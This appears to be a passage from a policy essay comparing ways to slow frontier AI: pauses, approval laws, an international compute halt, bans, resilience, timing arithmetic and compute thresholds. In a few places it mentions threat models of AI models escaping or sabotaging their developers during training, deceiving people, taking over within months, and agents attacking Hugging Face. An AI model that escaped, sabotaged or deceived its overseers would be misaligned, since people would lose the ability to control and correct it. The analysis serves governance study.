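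Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, goes further and offers two options. Johnson describes the first as limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. The second is to block the training or deployment of new models until the company has developed matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because a company that makes its models safer sooner may then move ahead sooner. Lifland prefers the computing cap. A cap doesn't reward safety work in this way, but an inspector can check compliance by counting chips and hours. The second option requires judging whether safety has kept up with capability, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

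Both routes have loopholes. Under a cap, a company could disguise research as service to customers, or find algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Under the second route, it could keep disputing what counts as a matching safeguard. Amodei suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. He rejects a general pause on AI development but would let the agency order one for particular models.

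### Approval before development and release

If a government only has the power to block a model, the model goes ahead unless an official acts, whereas under an approval system it waits until an official says yes. Drug regulators use approval systems, and this approach comes close to the burden of proof in the Wingspread Statement.

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would create such a system for AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill would first pause the development of advanced AI until the government had set up a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had issued safety rules, with scientific and technical advice from a new board. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its final approval before releasing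 the model to the public. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

Requiring a plan before development lets someone ask about the safeguards before training begins. If a model might escape or sabotage its developer during training, a test before release would come too late. Casar also objects to letting each company act on its own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry."

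The initial pause would probably be expensive. It would end when a new department had hired its staff and finished its rules, so its length would have little to do with the danger. If that took three years, developers would have to wait even if researchers had solved the main safety problems in one. If the department hurried to end the pause, it might write poor rules.

The pause would also begin whether or not other countries joined, although the bill tells the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. In the example with three measures, this means starting the pause while *q*, the chance that rivals join, may still be low. Supporters can reply that an American pause might raise *q* by convincing China that the United States is serious. Lifland makes a similar argument for pausing as soon as possible.

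A company could try to avoid the bill by moving development abroad. It could also submit an honest plan that proved wrong, because developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The bill may also leave a gap at the final stage, because its last check comes before public deployment and a company could gain a great deal from a model it used only for its own research. Amodei's proposals are lighter overall but cover internal use explicitly.

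### An international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would bind governments as well as companies. It is based on an estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition that tried to recruit nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

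The agreement limits training by counting floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs while training a model. It sets two compute thresholds:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and coalition authorities monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without approval or monitoring.

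The agreement's upper limit is low, a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much computing. The researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

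Verification relies on monitoring chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that few companies can make. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. The coalition would then track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inside these facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement permits, or training new ones. Inspectors would start with continuing physical access and later rely more on tamper-resistant devices in the chips.

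If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²². The 16-chip limit would therefore make a forbidden training run very slow but would do little to slow an unapproved run just above the lower threshold. Ten hidden groups of 16 chips, if they could work together without losing speed, would reach the upper threshold in about ten weeks.

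Counting chips also doesn't stop developers from finding better algorithms, which let them train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The agreement therefore prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, since researchers can develop ideas without large amounts of hardware. Unlike the lighter measures, it also restricts what scientists may study.

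The researchers acknowledge that the agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian power, though they think fewer than the current path does. These drawbacks could last for decades, because the halt is supposed to continue until people can develop superintelligence safely.

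The proposal, published in November 2025, said it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. AI has progressed very fast in the year since. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today can be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025, so the proposed limit would now allow more dangerous models. Governments could lower the limit, but that would also ban more of the useful models.

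### A permanent ban

Unlike a halt, a permanent ban does not end when some condition is met. People might prefer a ban if they think that nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence, or that companies and governments under pressure would declare the problem solved too early.

Among current American bills, the Sanders-Casar proposal comes closest. Besides the temporary pause, it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. TechSpot reports that developers who ignored the ban could go to prison for 20 years.

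Because officials can't wait for proof that a system could destroy humanity, the bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This lets officials apply the ban earlier, but it may also make the ban far too broad. Amodei writes that the models of 2023, unlike today's, couldn't deceive people significantly. Read literally, the deception clause could therefore ban models that people already use every day. To spare those models, regulators would have to read the clause more narrowly and decide how much deception is too much.

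A ban also needs a way to find violators before they succeed. This would probably mean controls on chips and research like those in the international agreement, but with no end date. The controls would become harder to maintain as chips improved and algorithms needed less computing. A developer might also stay just outside the ban's definition of superintelligence, for example by combining many specialised systems that together did most of what a superintelligence could do.

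People who share Bostrom's hope that superintelligence could greatly postpone death would see a permanent ban as giving up more than any other measure here, but those who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would see the ban as giving up very little, since nobody would have lived to enjoy the benefits.

### Building resilience instead

All these measures act on the people who develop AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan instead emphasise societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want to reform institutions so that society can cope with powerful AI.

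They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss an earlier form of this idea. Developers of self-driving cars have to learn from failures on real roads, where people may not want to be the guinea pigs, so the outside world already slows development.

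Resilience fits Turner and Hartzell's category of reducing harm while the activity goes on. Software companies could fix security holes before an AI system found them, and health agencies could get better at detecting new diseases. Anthropic did some of this when the six-week delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The great advantage of resilience is that it doesn't depend on *q*. A repaired computer network is harder to attack whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or a stolen one. Governments can start without a treaty, and most of the work would be worth doing even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong. But it costs public money, and much of the burden falls on hospitals, water companies and other organisations that had no part in creating the risk.

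The argument about pace is less convincing for attacks than for ordinary uses. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them. If Amodei is right that a swarm could threaten the whole internet within a year, most institutions won't reform in time. And if superintelligence arrives and people can't control it, repaired software and better hospitals may not help much. Resilience is therefore a strong complement to restraint, but it can replace restraint only if Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that AI will leave society enough time to adapt.

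### The measures compared

| Measure | What it binds | Who checks | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | What companies publish | Mostly the company, then its readers | Outsiders don't know the risks | Staff time, some secrecy | Vague reports, not looking for incidents |
| Tests with power to block | Release, and in some versions training and internal use | Agency or licensed tester; a judge in Anthropic's October draft | A company excuses its own risky model | Delayed models | Preparing for the test, changing the model later |
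| Embedded evaluators | Access to staff and processes | Outside assessors inside the company | Nobody can verify promises | Trade secrets | Hiding sensitive work, befriending evaluators |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of new models in capabilities research | Evaluators or an agency | AI speeds up its own development | Slower research | Small steps, relabelled research |
| Approval system | Development plans and public release | New federal department | Dangerous work starts before anyone reviews it | A pause of unknown length, possible loss of the lead | Moving abroad, relying on internal use |
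| International halt | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Coalition inspectors and intelligence agencies | Rivals continue when one country stops | Lost benefits, possibly for decades | Hidden chips, better algorithms |
| Permanent ban | Superintelligence and its precursors | Regulators, probably with chip controls | People lift a halt too early | Lost benefits for good | Staying just inside the definition |
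| Resilience | No developer | Whoever runs each system | Harm spreads through weak defences | Public money, work for potential victims | Attacks that move faster than repairs |

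## Deciding when to act

After choosing a measure, a government still has to decide when to start it. It could bring in an approval system next month, when models reach some level of capability, or after the first serious accident. It will know little about the danger early on, but if it waits to learn more, the measure may no longer help.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they do, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Its members could not have foreseen how thoroughly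 people would rebuild cities around cars, a change that was hard to reverse once made.

The Collingridge dilemma is harder to manage for AI than for earlier technologies. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that earlier technologies took decades to get from the basic breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI capabilities advance in months. Regulators therefore have less time to act after they know enough and before it is too late. Some steps are also permanent, such as publishing a model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

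Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists had already worked out why a correctable choice is worth more. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. People who dam a valley can't get it back, but if they wait, they can still build the dam next year, when they will know more about what the valley is worth. Comparing the expected costs and benefits of building today leaves out this advantage of waiting, which economists call option value.

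Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always the cautious one. Leaving the valley alone is both cautious and reversible. Waiting to regulate AI lets development continue, and that development may be irreversible. But a regulation can also be hard to reverse if an agency and the companies that have adapted to its rules come to depend on it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. There is a probability of 0.2 that a technology will do harm of 100. A measure that costs 15 would prevent all of the harm if a government adopted it now. The government could instead wait to learn whether the danger is real and pay for the measure only if it is, but by then the measure would prevent only a share *s* of the harm. The expected costs are:

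- acting now: 15
- doing nothing: 0.2 × 100 = 20
- waiting to learn: 0.2 × (15 + 100(1 - *s*)) = 23 - 20*s*

Acting now is better than waiting when *s*, the share of the harm that a late measure would still prevent, is below 0.4. Waiting costs 7 if a late measure would prevent 80% of the harm, but 19 if it would prevent 20%. In the second case, the government should act before it knows whether the danger is real.

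Now suppose *s* is 0.2, but spending 2 on preparation would raise it to 0.8. The government could, for example, train inspectors or agree with other countries on how to count chips. Preparing and then waiting costs 2 + 7 = 9, less than any other choice.

This result depends on how likely the harm is.

| Choice | Cost if harm has a 2% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 20 | 50 |
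| Act now | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait without preparing | 1.9 | 19 | 47.5 |
| Prepare, then wait | 2.7 | 9 | 19.5 |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss if the probability of disaster is between about 3% and 37%. Someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 35% would disagree about most other AI policy, but both should want the government to prepare. This helps explain why so many people signed the July statement, in which they ask only for the ability to slow down. Above 37%, acting now has a lower expected loss, so the agreement could break down just as the danger became more obvious.

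### Building the brakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026). He calls the idea "building the brakes," which means giving people the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He thinks the case for having this option is quite strong, and the hard questions are about whether real governments could use it well.

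Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare by protecting whistleblowers, gaining the power to collect information from developers, setting up secure channels for sharing information with allies, and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Building institutions takes a long time, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably finish too late. Winter and Bullock say these steps would impose only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for whistleblower protection, but their list also includes mandatory testing before release, which could delay a product.

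Preparing and waiting beats acting now in the example only under conditions that may not hold for AI. The government has to learn of the danger in time. If it has only an even chance of a timely warning, and otherwise suffers the whole harm, preparing and waiting costs 15.5, slightly more than acting now. The preparation also has to work. Unless it raises *s* to at least 0.5, acting now costs less.

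Acting now looks better still if the government can undo the measure. Suppose it can recover 10 of the 15 if the danger turns out not to be real. Acting now then costs 15 - 0.8 × 10 = 7, less than the 9 for preparing. A precaution that the government can credibly reverse is therefore easier to justify early, which is one reason to draft the terms for ending a law carefully.

The tools for restraining AI development can also be dangerous. Carlsmith's main worry is that international restraint could concentrate power, and he thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms would be much scarier than monitoring chips. A government that prepares for such restraint acquires some of these powers even if it never slows AI down.

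### How long to keep the brakes on

Once people have slowed AI down, they have to decide each year whether to keep delaying. Carlsmith compares how much another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI with the other risks people face in that year, assuming that safe superintelligence would remove them. About 0.75% of people die each year. For civilisation as a whole, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives future generations.

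He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year and so requires faster progress, but Carlsmith thinks that figure is too high.

On either view, how fast the risk is falling matters much more than its level. There is good reason to wait another year if the risk is 5% and falling by two points a year, but not if it is 50% and research can't reduce it, unless people are willing to give up superintelligence altogether. Carlsmith therefore criticises people who would restrain AI over a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly safety research is progressing, and people who would end a pause only after something like a formal proof of safety.

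A pause probably also can't last indefinitely. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because fewer people would be working on algorithms and they would have less computing power for experiments. Even so, Carlsmith doubts that an international pause could hold for decades, though he thinks it could probably hold for a few years. If people can get only a few years of delay, they shouldn't use them when there is little to learn.

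### Learning by using AI

The example with preparation assumes that a government learns about the danger simply by waiting. But if regulators can learn about AI's harms only by watching people use it, delaying its use also delays the learning, as the economist Joshua Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*.

His model has two periods. Using AI fully for one period brings a benefit *b*. If AI is harmful, full use also does damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. The regulator starts with a probability *μ* that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of use, from 0 with no use to 1 with full use.

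Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the probability of harm is 0.35, and both periods count equally. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 - 0.35 × 3 = -0.05, so a regulator who considered only that period would refuse. But by the second period the regulator will know whether AI is harmful. With probability 0.65 it is harmless and brings another 1; otherwise the regulator stops it and gets 0. The total expected value is -0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60, so the regulator should allow full use immediately, despite the small expected loss in the first period.

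This changes if nobody can withdraw AI after adopting it. Full use is then worth -0.10, because any damage continues into the second period. With these numbers, the regulator does best by allowing a little under half of full use at first, which provides some information and limits any continuing damage. More generally, Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and can make a pessimistic one less cautious.

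If researchers can discover the harms in a laboratory, without adopting the technology, the chance to learn never justifies faster adoption. This chance can justify delay if adoption is irreversible, but makes no difference if adoption is reversible.

Both ways of learning matter for AI. A laboratory can't reproduce what happens to schools when millions of students use chatbots. Gans is mainly concerned with such harms, including job losses and misinformation, which he says are not unprecedented. His argument for speed is much weaker for the dangers behind the July statement. People learned about the agents that attacked Hugging Face through testing, before any wide release. In addition, the model assumes that damage in the first period yields information that the regulator can use in the second. There may be no second period if people lose control of a superintelligence in the first.

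Even for ordinary harms, learning by use depends on somebody reporting what happens. Suppose adoption is reversible but companies conceal half of the harmful cases. In the same example, immediate full use is then worth only 0.25, because the regulator sometimes lets a harmful technology continue. If companies conceal every case, it isn't worth allowing at all. The case for learning by use therefore also supports requiring companies to report what they learn.

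### How much evidence to demand

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends rules of this kind against politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of advanced models, several members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence if they pursue "highly committal" policy.

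Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they argue that demanding too much of it before acting can prevent people from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure. And a record of success can mislead people about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986.

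They also compare today's demands for evidence with those made by defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence." The comparison shows that people have used this argument to delay badly needed regulation. But people would also make the argument about a safe technology, so the comparison doesn't show that the argument is wrong about AI.

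Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process regulation is more useful. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. They list 15 process measures that would produce evidence about AI, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 in February 2025, a government AI institute.

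This leaves less to argue about than first appears. Bommasani's group applied its high standard only to highly committal policy. It also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Dawn Song, a member of Bommasani's group, later signed the July statement.

The two sides could still disagree about expensive measures that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues say that, at worst, a registration rule creates some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for registration, but embedded evaluators and required tests cost companies much more. Casper and colleagues also consider the objection that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this will happen only if the reports persuade policymakers that stricter rules are necessary, which is the purpose of collecting evidence.

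### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt."

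Amodei still thinks the letter came too early. He compares studying the alignment of 2023 models to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If a pause can last a few years at most, this is a strong argument for saving it until there are models worth studying.

This argument is weaker against the signatories' demands as a whole. Writing safety protocols and finding auditors doesn't require a model that can deceive people, and Amodei's own plan calls for similar work. If companies and governments had begun that work in 2023, they might have finished some of it by now. But they could also have begun it without a pause, and six months would not have been long enough to build institutions that could verify a pause.

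The letter's signatories asked only for a pause in training more powerful models. People could have gone on using GPT-4 during the pause, and regulators could have gone on learning from it. Gans, however, takes the letter as a call to pause the adoption of AI, which would also have stopped people from learning by use. His argument applies better to the benefits and dangers of later models, which nobody could have discovered by using GPT-4.

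The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 also doesn't settle whether the letter was premature. In the example, a government that waits without preparing suffers no harm 80% of the time, even when waiting was the wrong choice. Amodei can point to the better models researchers now have to study, while the signatories can point out that, more than three years later, nobody has built the tools to slow down.

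### Signs of acceleration

New evidence on 5 November 2026 made waiting look more dangerous. Staff from METR had spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

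The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

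A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about twelve. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, and she reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold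 for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Most forecasters hadn't expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The team now thinks that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down, and calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause, because Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, but that many others are sceptical.

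Faster AI progress makes it harder to finish preparing in time. Suppose that passing a law and setting up an agency takes 18 months. In that time, models would improve as much as they used to in three years if progress were twice as fast as before, or in just under two years if it were 1.3 times as fast. In the earlier example, if the tools are only half-built when the danger arrives and *s* reaches only 0.4, preparing first costs 17 and acting now costs 15. Two people who accept METR's range could therefore still disagree about whether it is too late to prepare first.

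The strongest measures need tools that nobody has built, and if governments imposed a pause now, it might fail because of the problems those tools are meant to solve. The acceleration is a better argument for starting whatever can begin immediately, such as a waiting period inside each company, and using the time gained to build the tools.

METR's work also shows how late a warning can come. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early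 warning threshold. That finding came nearly four months after 15 July. At twice the old rate, that is enough time for more than seven months' worth of progress.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that AI progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only with data from unreleased models. Measurement may also become less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A government that plans to wait for clear evidence therefore needs access to AI companies now.

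The public still can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it leaves lawmakers to decide how urgently to act based on a summary of evidence they haven't seen. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

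### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have acted on incomplete evidence before, and the best-known success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted by Casper and colleagues, write, "It was the prediction that motivated people to check for damage."

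In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. When governments signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs, air movements or solar activity had caused the hole. They also had not firmly established that ozone was declining around the world. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the dangers rested on scientific theories rather than firm data.

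The negotiators had good reason not to wait until the damage was certain. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the ozone layer would have remained exposed long after production stopped. In the example's terms, *s* was low and falling.

But they began with gradual cuts rather than a ban. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Developing countries with low use got ten more years. These cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, but governments could agree to them in 1987, and the treaty made them easy to strengthen. It required the parties to review the science at least every four years from 1990, and it let a large majority tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered without every country ratifying a new treaty.

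Within weeks of the signing, measurements from research aircraft over Antarctica strongly supported the theory that chlorine was destroying the ozone, and in March 1988 an international panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere too. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved the date forward to 1996. The first cuts made later ones cheaper to comply with, because chemical companies now knew they would have customers for substitutes.

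An AI agreement could copy this pattern by starting with a modest limit and tightening it as researchers learn more. However, the negotiators in 1987 had years to correct their first cuts, which were too weak, because ozone loss was gradual and scientists could measure it. If AI goes from speeding up research to escaping human control within months, there might be no time to tighten a weak first limit. Reviews would also have to be much more frequent. At the rate METR estimates for Anthropic, four years between reviews would allow as much progress as eight years used to.

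## Writing down whom a measure covers, what triggers it and how it ends

The Montreal Protocol named the chemicals it covered and gave a date for each cut. "Test dangerous AI models before release" is much vaguer. Before an official can enforce it, someone has to specify which models it covers, what event starts the duty, who has to prove what, and when the duty ends. Depending on those details, a testing law could delay every new model or none.

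### Drawing the line by computing power

Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computing that went into a model to decide which models to cover. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk." According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that qualify it for this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue threshold for companies. New York adopted both Californian figures when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The amended version takes effect in January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*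 (2026).

| Law | Line for models | Line for companies | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | None | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, for the heavier duties | Since 1 January 2026 |
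| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | From 1 January 2027 |

A compute threshold is attractive because a company knows before training starts whether a model will cross it. Developers have to plan training and allocate the computing in advance, according to Recital 112 of the EU Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An inspector can also check the figure without running the model.

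But the danger depends on what a model can do, which the amount of computing used to train it measures only indirectly. The EU set its threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2023. If better algorithms have halved the computing needed every eight months since the middle of that year, the rate Carlsmith cites, a model that would have taken 10²⁵ operations to train in mid-2023 now takes about 2.6 × 10²³, nearly 40 times fewer, and the law's presumption doesn't cover it.

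The same threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, because companies have far more computing power than they did in 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. A fixed threshold therefore comes to miss dangerous models while also covering ordinary products, and raising or lowering it fixes only one of these problems.

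Anthropic has supplied some evidence that the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses some leading models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The state laws may still cover those models, because California and New York add up the original training run and all later modifications, whereas the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's figure is for single training runs. If a record-setting model's total does fall below the threshold, California won't require a safety report for it, since that requirement applies only to new or substantially modified "frontier models." The state will only encourage the company to report incidents involving the model.

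Distillation opens another gap because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has no such clause.

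Someone must have the power to change a threshold when it goes out of date. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure without a new act of parliament. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the figure among the Commission's priorities in February, but by April the Commission had not committed to an update. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. At Carlsmith's rate, the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.8 between one annual recommendation and the next. A draft could instead lower the threshold automatically on a published schedule unless the agency stops it. That would cover more harmless models, so it makes sense only if the first duty it triggers is light, such as registration.

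### Drawing it by revenue

California uses a revenue threshold to spare small companies some requirements. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

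Revenue is easy to audit, but it has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales would count as small, even if it were training the most capable model in the world. A company could also keep its best model for its own research, which brings in no direct revenue. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that passes $500 million in January escapes the heavier duties until the following January. At the present rate of progress, several generations of models could appear in that time.

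Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on spending on computing, as New York originally did, setting it at $100 million. This would cover the rich start-up, but it would also reward companies for finding cheaper ways to train models.

Amodei's federal proposal would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A relative definition like this doesn't go out of date, but a company can't tell whether the law covers it without knowing how good its rivals' secret, unreleased models are.

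### Drawing it by capability

The obvious alternative is to measure what a model can do. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using a model's perplexity at the end of pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. Under his proposal, companies would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

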